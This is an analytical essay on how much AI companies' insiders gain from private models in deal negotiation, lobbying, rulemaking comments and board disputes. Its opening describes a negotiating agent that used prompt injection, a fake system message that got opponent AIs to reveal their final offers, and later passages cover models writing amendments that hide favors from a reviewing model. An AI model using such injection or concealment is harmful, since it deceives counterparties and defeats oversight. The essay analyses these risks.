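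An agent called "Inject+Voss", which claimed more value than any other, showed the need for protection. It used prompt injection, meaning text that another AI mistakes for an instruction. The agent sent what looked like a system message, asking the opponent to list its opening offer, a middle offer and its best and final offer, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. Many opponents answered, and the agent then pressed them for the terms they had revealed. They rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

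An insider group that knew which public model its opponents used could prepare such a trick privately by trying thousands of messages on that model until one worked. But an opponent who read the AI's replies before sending them would probably catch one that gave away their final offer.

### What sets the price of a large deal

In the data center example, let *s* be the share of the gains that the AI company claims. The price is then

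company's limit − *s* × (company's limit − operator's limit).

A better negotiator can raise *s*, but the limits depend mainly on each side's alternatives to a deal. The next table compares an even split with a 60% share for the AI company, which is roughly what GPT-5 got against the students.

| Situation | Range ($ million) | Price at an even split | Price if the company takes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
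| Original alternatives | 800–1,000 | 900 | 880 |
| The company finds another supplier at 900 | 800–900 | 850 | 840 |
| The operator finds another customer at 950 | 950–1,000 | 975 | 970 |
| The operator finds another customer at 1,050 | none | no deal | no deal |

With the original alternatives, the better negotiator saves $20 million, or about 2% of the contract. Finding a cheaper supplier saves $50 million even with ordinary bargaining. If the operator has another customer offering $950 million, the better negotiator saves only $5 million. AI might still help by searching for suppliers the company had overlooked, but that would be research rather than bargaining.

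Some deals are impossible at any price. *PieArena* includes a property sale in which the buyer demands complete freedom to change the site's use and the seller will sell only if the use stays the same. The right move is to walk away, and Zhu and colleagues excluded models that did not do so reliably. A merger can also fail if a regulator or the shareholders refuse the approval it needs, even if the buyer persuades the other company's chief executive to accept a lower price.

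Governments can use their legal powers to change the worst terms the other side will accept, even without a better argument or a better AI model. Suppose a government offers an AI company a contract that would earn it $60 million, but insists on a clause that the company expects to cost it $100 million. Accepting would lose the company $40 million, so it should refuse. But if the government can also lawfully cancel other contracts that earn the company $90 million, refusing would lose it more than accepting, so it should accept.

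The company has a comparable advantage if the government needs its AI and no other supplier has anything close. It would have this advantage even if its executives negotiated without AI.

Knowing the other side's limit can be worth more than ordinary bargaining skill. Assume the AI company knows only that the operator's limit is somewhere between $700 million and $900 million, with every value equally likely, and can make one final offer. The offer that maximizes its expected gain is $850 million. The operator accepts 75% of the time, and the company then gains $150 million compared with its own alternative, for an average of

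0.75 × $150 million = $112.5 million.

If the company knew the limit exactly, it could offer just above it every time and gain an average of $200 million. The information would be worth up to $87.5 million, over four times as much as the larger share in the first row of the table. This assumes the operator believes the offer is final and will accept any profit, however small. But people sometimes reject offers they consider unfair. In Osaka, they refused about 14% of GPT-5.4's unequal opening offers, though only about 2% when the AI's earnings could decide another participant's pay. Still, the example shows why a leaked email about a supplier's debts, or an opponent's chatbot that reveals its final offer, could be more valuable than a more eloquent negotiator.

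Investment terms carry a different danger, because the people negotiating do not bear the full cost. An investor might give up a board seat in return for buying shares at $50 million below their value, a discount that the company's existing shareholders pay for. If the executives own 10% of the existing shares, keeping the investor off the board costs them $5 million and the other shareholders $45 million. In negotiation research, this counts as creating value, because both the executives and the investor prefer the deal. A model that excels at finding such trades could help insiders secure control mostly at other shareholders' expense.

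### AI as preparation and live coach

An executive is unlikely to let a model negotiate a merger alone. More realistically, the model would prepare the executive beforehand, read each contract draft and suggest replies during the talks. This avoids some weaknesses of AI negotiators. In Osaka, people made slightly better offers to another person than to an AI, and a fake system message would not fool a human.

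It may also help with a problem described in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), a paper from the software company Salesforce. AI buyers and sellers negotiated the price and nine other terms of a car sale, and some had a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The models identified those priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but tended to give the other side what it wanted without getting enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one.

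In the board vote, a model that has read years of correspondence might correctly conclude that one director cares most about outside safety testing. If it also negotiated, it might promise the testing without asking for anything in return, while an experienced executive would offer it in exchange for the director's vote. The models in the experiment were Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, open-weight models from 2025, and stronger ones may bargain better. Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring the models to name something to demand with every concession, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

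Access to advice does not guarantee better results either. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared groups of people who bargained without AI with groups who had access to an adviser, a live coach, or a delegate that could bargain for them. The groups without AI had an average score of 0.54 for their combined gains. Access to the adviser added 0.01, the coach 0.03 and the delegate 0.08. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it lost significance after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The delegate may have added more because it acts on its own advice, while people can ignore an adviser or a coach. Because the scores combine the gains of everyone in a group, they do not show how much a coach would help one side against the other.

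The evidence for preparation is stronger, since the winning agent in the MIT competition relied on it and the scaffold in *PieArena* helped weaker models. Both results come from AI negotiators, but negotiation courses have long taught people the same steps, and a model can carry them out in full before every meeting. Over months of talks, it could track hundreds of contract terms and warn the executive when a small change in one draft undoes a concession in an earlier one.

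The walk-away limit may be the most useful thing to settle in advance. In the car negotiations, the final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on what the two sides valued. An executive who asks a model for advice only after hearing the other side's opening offer could get a recommendation skewed toward that offer.

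## How do AI companies use AI and inside knowledge in lobbying?

An AI company also needs things it cannot get through a contract, such as an acceptable law or a regulator's approval. Lobbying is the organized effort to get them. Much of it is reading and writing, which language models do well, but it also depends on officials agreeing to listen.

American lobbying disclosures list what a company spent, the issues it raised and the offices it contacted, but not the software its lobbyists used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much AI companies rely on their own models, released or unreleased, when they lobby. The available evidence comes from tests of AI on individual lobbying tasks and from the companies' public record of spending, campaigning and meetings.

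### Finding the bills that matter

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) describes an early test in which an OpenAI model read a bill's summary and a company's description of its business, then judged whether the bill might affect the company. The model was right on 75.1% of 485 bill-company pairs. Always answering "no" would have been right on 70.9%, or about 20 fewer pairs. The model's predecessor was right on only 52.2%.

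The model also wrote letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, supported letting the government negotiate drug prices, which would probably have hurt the company. Nay then reminded the model that Alkermes wanted profits and told it to give broader reasons for its requested changes. The next letter asked the government to consider the cost of drug research when negotiating.

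*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for AI, adopted the bill-matching task and noted that a company could improve the results by adding its own internal data. Today's models are far better, but finding relevant bills is not always difficult. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* counted at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current Congress. A small staff could follow those without AI, though following fifty state legislatures as well would be much harder.

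### Small changes that are hard to notice

Suppose a bill requires safety tests for every AI model a company "develops". If an amendment changes "develops" to "releases", the requirement no longer covers models the company uses only internally. Someone skimming a thousand pages could mistake this for a stylistic edit.

The political scientist Amy McKay calls small provisions that serve a narrow interest "microlegislation". In Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier worry that AI could mass-produce them. They imagine a system that would draft many small changes, estimate whether a reader would notice that they matter, and calculate what each was worth to the client. It would then work out how to get the best ones adopted, for example through an allied group or a campaign contribution.

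The system Sanders and Schneier describe did not exist when they wrote, but lobbyists already use the tactic. A 2013 Massachusetts bill restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data, which pleased privacy advocates. Microsoft's lobbyists were behind the bill and aimed to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) had one AI model write amendments that secretly favored a company and a second model try to pick that company from a short list. The second model succeeded with 43% to 83% of first drafts, depending on the model. Its success rate fell by 14 to 42 percentage points after the first model revised its drafts in response to criticism.

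The models were weak by current standards, and a real reviewer would not have a short list of suspects. Stronger reviewing models caught more of the hidden favors. A legislator's office could therefore get some protection by checking every amendment with a good public model, but it would get less against a company with a much better private model.

A company that tries repeatedly also has an advantage. If reviewers catch 60% of hidden favors and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

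1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%.

Reviewers who catch one would probably look harder at the company's other proposals. Sanders and Schneier recommend narrower bills and more time between an amendment and the vote, which would give reviewers a better chance of catching one.

### Laws that AI helped write

Governments have also begun to use AI in lawmaking. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* describes a Brazilian municipality that in 2023 passed the first law known to be written by AI. The legislators who voted on it did not know that ChatGPT had been used. Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative law since 2020. In 2024, the US House Clerk's office began using AI to speed up cost estimates for bills and to work out how new bills relate to existing law.

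AI could make legislators less dependent on lobbyists, who offer them free research and drafting. Sanders and Schneier cite a study of state legislatures which found that those with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. A part-time legislator with no staff could now ask a chatbot instead. But if the bill is about AI, it may regulate the company that supplies the chatbot.

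### Predicting votes

A lobbyist with limited time wants to know which legislators are undecided. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used language models to predict 27,770 votes by 710 members. The models received basic facts about each member and anonymized speeches from the debate. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the best version scored 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting the most common vote.

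The member's national party was the most useful fact. The arguments in the debate made little difference. When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones arguing the opposite side, the score of one version fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The best version almost never predicted that a member would abstain. For the centrist and left-leaning groups, it usually got the group's position right, and most of its mistakes were about members who broke with their group.

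Lobbyists most need to identify the undecided members. In a legislature with 90 loyal party members and 10 undecided ones, a model that predicts 95% of the loyal members' votes correctly and does no better than chance on the rest will be right about 90.5% of votes overall, but it won't help a lobbyist choose whom to visit. The European test used only public information and models from 2024, so newer models with private notes from past meetings might do better.

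### Comments on proposed rules

When an American agency writes detailed rules under a law, it publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. Courts require the agency to respond to significant comments. For *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to trace the comments' influence on the final rules.

Among comments that matched a provision the agency later modified, the agency adopted wording directly from 11% and took up the substance of another 12% in its own words. For provisions the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%. These figures cover only comments that matched a change, and the agency might have made some of the changes anyway. The researchers could link only about 18% of all comments to any response.

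Spangher and colleagues also had models comment on 558 proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a real commenter had made. Some of the others may have been good ideas that nobody else had thought of, but the AI comments were more general and less forceful than people's. Of GPT-5 mini's claims, 5% opposed a proposal outright and fewer than 1% drew on experience, compared with 30% and 6% of people's claims. A company can correct for this by giving the model its own cost data and engineers' reports. A union or charity can do the same if it has the facts and the time to assemble them.

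When an AI and a real commenter addressed the same issue, most models' positions matched those of government or industry most often and those of labor unions least often. The positions of the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B matched those of government commenters 47% of the time and those of unions 26%. For the newer GPT-5, the gap between industry and unions was much smaller, at 68% to 61%. Telling the models to argue like union advocates did not remove the difference. A union that relies on a chatbot's first draft may therefore get a weaker version of its case.

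Large companies already had an advantage in rulemaking before AI. Spangher and colleagues cite Wagner's theory that industry and law firms dominate it because they write in the technical and legal terms that agencies have to address. The comments fit the theory, since 63% of industry claims were mainly about economics and 67% of law firms' claims were mainly about the law, while individuals raised a wide range of concerns. This does not prove that industry comments succeeded more often. AI could help individuals write in legal terms, but they would still need to know which facts matter legally.

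### What the companies spend

AI companies are spending much more on ordinary lobbying. Anthropic spent $360,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million a year later, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $2 million, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Meta spent $5.99 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, by POGO's count.

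Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google were the biggest spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

The increase in Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending does not show whether their models can replace lobbyists. Replacing lobbyists might have reduced spending, but AI could also make each lobbyist more effective and therefore more worth hiring. Having some of the world's best models has not protected Anthropic from the government. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline, and Anthropic had to scramble to negotiate.

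### The 2026 elections

People connected to AI companies also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded Leading the Future. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which says it wants tighter regulation than its rival does. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go toward elections.

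The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes him as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Because Anthropic's allies and OpenAI's were on opposite sides, any strategic help from the companies' models would have partly canceled out.

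In the general election, AI super PACs spent the most, about $4.1 million, on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some Democratic victories partly to voters' anger about AI data centers.

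White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio race. Supporters of AI regulation backed a candidate in Colorado who unseated a Republican member of Congress.

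White also explains that a high win rate would not have proved much, because these groups give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to gain their loyalty. If a group backs only candidates who already have a 90% chance of winning, about 90% of them will win even if its money has no effect.

Nobody outside the groups knows whether they used AI to plan their campaigns, so the results are weak evidence about AI advice. They do show that money and connections to the leading AI companies were not enough to make up for an unpopular cause.

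### Inside knowledge

AI companies know what their unreleased models can do, and outside lobbyists can't learn this from a public chatbot. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Washington while the Trump administration was preparing a voluntary review process for the most advanced models. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, his meetings with the White House and other officials were mainly about the abilities of Astra, a model family that OpenAI had not yet released.

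Such briefings can be useful to the public, because officials would be worse prepared if companies kept their models' abilities secret. But the company chooses what to show and when. Seeing a model make scientific discoveries might encourage officials to support faster AI development, while seeing it hack might encourage them to restrict development. Officials could reduce this influence by choosing some of the tests themselves and having their own experts run them.

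OpenAI and Anthropic have also worked together on the review process, despite their rivalry. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, The Information reports that both pushed the government to review competitors' models too, including those of Meta and SpaceXAI. They discussed how to design a test of abilities such as hacking to determine which models needed a longer review. Some rivals wanted the government to focus on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models they considered the most capable.

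A company that has tested its next model can predict whether a proposed threshold would apply to that model. It can then argue for a different threshold on technical grounds without revealing why it cares. There is no evidence that either company did this. Reviewing every capable model could also make people safer, whatever the motives of those who propose it. But as former diplomat James Andrew Lewis says in Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

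The advantage here comes from expertise and access. Altman did not need an AI strategist to get a White House meeting, and officials wanted to hear from OpenAI about Astra because no one else could tell them about it.

### Would better text change the outcome?

Political scientists have found that good information alone often achieves little. In the experiments by Camp and colleagues, research from well-connected lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' public support for bills. McKay studied 564 amendments that a Senate committee considered in 2009 for the health care law known as Obamacare. She found that some lobbyists' comments became amendments almost directly, and that amendments were more likely to pass when the groups behind them had given money to senators on the committee. Donors may have chosen senators who already agreed with them, so the money may not explain the whole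 difference.

Better text is worth more to people who already have access. The chance of success is roughly

chance of a hearing × chance of persuading the official who listens.

The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that AI raises the second chance from 10% to 15% for everyone.

| Who is lobbying | Chance of a hearing | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with good access | 80% | 8% | 12% |
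| Small charity | 5% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Small charity, if AI makes hearings ten times scarcer | 0.5% | – | 0.075% |

The same improvement in writing adds 4 percentage points for the company and a quarter of a point for the charity. If cheap AI also leads to officials receiving far more submissions, the charity could end up worse off than before anyone had AI, while the company would still have its meetings with officials.

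Nay hoped that cheaper lobbying would help nonprofits and ordinary citizens more than rich organizations, but thought campaign donations probably mattered more than anything a language model could write. Sanders and Schneier expect AI to strengthen the already powerful, because it cannot supply access or money.

Outsiders have better prospects in rulemaking, where agencies must answer significant comments even from people they would never agree to meet. A charity that uses a public model to find a legal error in a proposed rule could get a response without knowing anyone at the agency. Agencies might handle the extra comments by using AI themselves, and at least seven already report using it to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues.

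Companies may gain more from AI in state and local politics than in national politics. Sanders and Schneier point out that AI could let one lobbying operation work in many legislatures at once, including places where winning a seat costs only tens of thousands of dollars. A local group using a public chatbot could watch its own legislature just as closely, but it would have to notice a bill the company backs before the vote.

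## How far ahead does private access put insiders?

The chief executive in the board example could have four kinds of help that the directors lack: a stronger model, a version trained for a purpose such as persuasion, more computing power for each question, and data about the people to be persuaded. Opponents would find some of these much easier to match than others.

Computing power is for sale, and using more of it on one question soon stops helping. A forecaster can run many copies of a model and average their answers. This removes errors that differ from copy to copy but leaves the errors that all copies share. With *n* copies, the typical error is

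√(shared error² + individual error² ÷ *n*).

Suppose the error shared by all copies is 8 percentage points and each copy's own error is 10. A single copy's forecast is then typically off by 12.8 points, the average of ten copies by 8.6, and the average of a thousand by 8.0. At $8 a forecast, a director who spent $80 would get nearly the same accuracy as an executive who spent $8,000.

Data is harder for outsiders to match. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs one could study which replies change people's minds, using far more conversations than the 56,283 used to train the reply-picking model in the *Science* study. If a doubtful director uses the company's chatbot, its servers may also hold the director's questions about the vote. There is no public evidence that any company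 has used conversations in either way.

### How long a model stays private

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff could use an early version from February 24, after a 24-hour safety review. By April 7, Anthropic had offered the model to a small number of partner organizations, for cybersecurity only, and had decided not to release it generally. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9.

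Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, gives two older examples from OpenAI.

| Model | When the clock starts | Time until public release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early form existed by November 2023 | About 10 months |
| Mythos-class Claude | Staff begin using it, February 2026 | About 3.5 months |

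The older delays overstate how long insiders had a useful adviser, because a model fresh from pretraining still needs post-training and testing. The 2026 figure may understate the lead, because by June Anthropic's staff may have had a newer model than the one the public was getting.

Shlegeris thinks competition has shortened the delays. He guesses that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate covers what insiders know but not what they can do with the newest models. Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time, so a legislator without such contacts would be further behind than he is. He also guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive, so the chief executive still knows a good deal that the staff do not.

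Some opponents will prefer an open-weight model, which they can run on their own computers so that no supplier sees their questions. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If insiders are 3.5 months ahead of the closed models on sale, they are about 7.5 months ahead of someone who relies on open weights. A rival AI company has unreleased models of its own, so insiders could have no lead over it, or could be behind.

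A company can also withhold some abilities from the public without withholding the whole model. Anthropic built Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. Axios reports that Fable passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Winning over a director is not one of those topics, so a director using Fable could presumably get advice about as good as what an executive gets from Mythos. The executive would gain more from a helpful-only version if their plan included something the public model refuses to discuss.

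### Signs of a larger lead

Companies' publications about their unreleased models suggest that a few months can make a great difference, at least in mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, but had raised the proven minimum share of the relevant points that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* then released a broad range of results from an "internal frontier model". By late November, an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the hypothesis produced with an unreleased research version of Claude, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too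 unsafe*.

Models are easier to train for mathematics than for politics because a computer can check a proof. These results therefore do not show that the unreleased models give better advice on a board vote. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. They said the advances spanned reasoning in several fields, but the article includes no measurements of persuasion or strategy.

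Outsiders can't easily fill that gap. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

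### How much each ability depends on the newest model

In persuasion, insiders gain little by keeping the base model secret. In the *Science* experiments, larger models were only slightly more persuasive, and extra training made a small open model as persuasive as a leading commercial one. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* presents this as evidence against the fear that larger models will concentrate influence among a few powerful actors.

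The small model's result slightly understates the insiders' lead, because it caught up with the GPT-4o of August 2024, and OpenAI's March 2025 version was already 3.5 points better at the same size. OpenAI's private post-training had produced an advantage that outsiders had not yet copied. Still, 3.5 points is less than the AI's lead over the elite debaters, and a group with a few skilled engineers and enough recorded conversations could close part of that gap.

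The newest model seems to matter more in forecasting. On the rough Metaculus scale that Scott Alexander uses on Astral Codex Ten, AI gains about 0.9 points a month. A six-month lead would then be worth

6 × 0.9 = 5.4 points,

which is about the distance he estimated in July between the best AI systems (31) and top professionals (36).

This figure is very rough, and it assumes that a trend observed in public models also holds for private ones. The trend may flatten if forecasters are near the limit of what can be predicted, in which case a six-month lead would give almost no advantage. Alexander also warns that the scale is logarithmic, so a point does not always represent the same amount of progress. The gap with the professionals may also have nearly closed since July, judging by the latest contest between teams.

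Converting the points into probabilities makes the lead look smaller. In Alexander's estimates of the best possible AI, when a market puts an event at 50% and the event happens, each additional point of skill raises the average forecast by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. A six-month lead would raise it by 1 to 2 percentage points, enough to change the chief executive's decision only in a close case.

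A good scaffold can outweigh such a lead. Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold is worth nine months of progress in the underlying model, or 8.1 points at the same rate. On these numbers, a director using a public model with a good scaffold would forecast better than an executive using a model six months newer without one. The executive could build a scaffold too, but that takes work, and directors can buy forecasts from companies that have already done it.

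Two years of progress in models improved the accuracy of simulating a particular director by only about half a percentage point, so insiders gain far more from access to private correspondence than from a private model. In negotiation, the advantage from a better model is intermediate. The stronger agent in Anthropic's Project Deal got noticeably better prices, but it was competing with Anthropic's smallest model, and the gap between the two was larger than a few months of progress would normally produce.

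Strategy may be where the newest model matters most, though the evidence comes from AI research rather than politics. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of choosing experiments, a 38% gain in efficiency was equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress. At that pace, efficiency doubles every three months:

1.38 ≈ 2^(1.4 ÷ 3).

A lead of 3.5 months would then more than double it. If political judgment improved as quickly, a short private lead could be decisive, but no comparable measurement exists for politics.

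### If companies stop releasing their best models

So far, insiders' lead has ended when companies have put their models on sale. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued in July 2026 that this could change. If five to seven companies have similar models, the price of access falls, and the profit comes from products built with the models. A company slightly ahead of its competitors might then do best by keeping its newest model to itself and using it to build products they cannot. The article acknowledges that this would probably destroy the income from selling access to models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejecting the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

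By November the argument for holding models back had shifted to safety. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, because many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some of those involved want to stop training new models, which would also stop the private lead from growing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

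A policy adopted to protect the public could therefore give insiders a much longer lead than any they have had. If the public model stays the same while the internal one improves, the lead grows by a month every month until a competitor releases something better. Shlegeris expects less pressure to release models if one company pulls well ahead, for example because its AI is speeding up its research. He adds that each month of lead would then represent more progress than it does now.

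Shlegeris thinks open-weight developers probably rely a good deal on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. If companies stopped selling access to their strongest models, open-weight developers would have no new answers to train on, and the four-month gap might widen just as it became more important.

Partial access would help the insiders' opponents. Anthropic let outside testers, including government organizations, examine Mythos Preview for harmful manipulation and other dangers, and the company published its test results six weeks after staff began using the model. Opponents who read such results learn roughly what the model can do, though they cannot ask it for advice.

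### Do companies already ask unreleased models for strategy?

The only direct suggestion that companies take strategic advice from unreleased models is hearsay from a reviewer of Alexander's draft. Alexander finds the idea "somewhat terrifying" but doesn't name the reviewer, a company or a decision based on such advice.

Some executives have probably asked an unreleased model for advice. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available for widespread internal use, and people with a capable assistant on their computer tend to ask it about their work. But an executive who asks for comments on a memo is using the model much as a customer would. The private lead matters only if the unreleased model gives advice that the public one would not have given, and the executive acts on it. Showing this would require internal records or testimony, as well as rerunning the same question on the model that was public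 at the time. No such comparison has been published, but a company with something to hide would have no reason to publish one.

### When both sides use the same supplier

Equal access removes the lead that comes from private access, but, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn, the supplier still has power over both sides because it decides what its models will argue for.

The crudest way for a supplier to disadvantage one side is to refuse to help it, but that customer would notice at once. Making that side's model slightly worse would be harder to detect. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to replies of human length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Suppose two campaigns use the same model to argue opposite sides, and their effects cancel out. If the supplier imposed those limits on one campaign, the other would gain an advantage of about 4 points, more than twice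 what a tenfold increase in training computation would be expected to add. The limited campaign would soon notice slow replies, but it might take short ones for the model's normal style. Limiting length alone might reduce its persuasive effect by less than both limits together.

Fable already transfers sensitive requests to a weaker model automatically. This is a safety measure, and nothing suggests that Anthropic uses it for political ends. But a company could use the same kind of software to send questions about its own regulation to a weaker model.

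A supplier could also weaken one side by making that side's model less accurate. In the experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the people they talked to could hardly tell the difference. A campaign whose model made false claims might persuade just as well in conversation, then lose its credibility when a journalist checked the claims.

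Customers can compare the answers of rival companies' models, but an open-weight model gives them more protection. Its developer still shaped which positions it argues well, but users can retrain it, and the developer cannot change their copy the week before a vote. Customers who choose an open-weight model currently give up about four months of progress, or 3.6 points on Alexander's forecasting scale.

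## Could insiders outmaneuver a board, a rival or a government?

The value of a private lead depends on the opponent. A director might change sides after one conversation, a rival AI company has unreleased models of its own, and a government can change the rules during the contest.

### What decided the OpenAI dispute

The best-known fight between a leading AI company's chief executive and its board began in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. According to Ohio Chamber's *What Happened in the World of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three others formed a majority of the six directors. Helen Toner, one of the four, later testified that the dismissal had no single cause. AJC (2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and resistance to board oversight.

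Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Over the weekend, it and other investors pressed the board to take Altman back, and on Sunday the board instead named an interim replacement. But more than 90% of employees signed a letter threatening to leave (*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*). Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return (Mollman 2023, *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO*). By the end of the month, Altman was officially back, OpenAI had a new three-member board, and Microsoft was to get a non-voting observer on it (Metz 2023).

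Argument seems to have played a small part in Altman's return. The directors had enough votes to dismiss him, but they failed to persuade executives and employees that it was right, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified that he did this to try to keep the company from being destroyed, so it was apparently not because anyone had refuted the case against Altman. The staff had changed the consequences of the board's decision, which a clever message to the directors could hardly have done.

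Better advice might have helped the losing side, OpenAI's board, most. OpenAI's management learned of Altman's dismissal from the public announcement. The board told Microsoft only shortly after telling Altman, and did not notify other investors. A competent adviser would have asked how staff would react and urged the directors to prepare an explanation. A board today could get that advice from a public chatbot.

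The employees had this power because OpenAI could not easily replace them. If AI takes over much of a company's research, as Forethought expects, a mass resignation will be a weaker threat, whether the staff are defending a chief executive or opposing one.

### From attitudes to votes

Suppose a board has nine directors, and each independently has a probability *p* of voting yes. The chance of a majority is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of

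C(9, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* directors from nine. If *p* is 50%, the chance of a majority is also 50%. If *p* is 60%, it is 73%. A 10-point gain with each director becomes a 23-point gain with the board.

But the persuasion experiments mostly measured attitudes, and 10 points on an attitude scale are not 10 points of probability. Assume that a director votes yes if their support for the plan is above some threshold, and that the chief executive can estimate this support only with a typical error of 20 points. Then

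*p* = Φ((estimated support − threshold) ÷ 20),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The table compares an evenly divided board, where the estimate for each director is exactly at the threshold, with a doubtful one, where each estimate is 20 points below it.

| Shift in attitude | Divided board: each director | Divided board: majority | Doubtful board: each director | Doubtful board: majority |
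|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 1 point | 52% | 55% | 17% | 1% |
| 5 points | 60% | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 13 points | 74% | 94% | 36% | 19% |

A 13-point shift is roughly the AI's full effect in the British policy experiments, and a 5-point shift is about its lead over elite debaters. A private lead of 1 point would still raise the chance of winning over a divided board by 5 percentage points, but it would hardly matter with a doubtful board. The 20-point error is invented, and real votes may follow attitudes less closely than in this calculation, as signatures did in the petition experiments.

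Directors also influence one another. Suppose three of the nine always vote as the chair does, and the other five decide alone. Raising everyone's probability of voting in favor from 50% to 60% gives a 62% chance of a majority, compared with 73% if all nine voted independently, because four votes depend on one person. Raising only the chair's probability to 60% gives 59%, while raising only one independent director's adds just 0.6 points. An adviser who can work out which directors follow which others may therefore be more useful than one who writes better arguments, although a chief executive who has sat through years of meetings may already know this.

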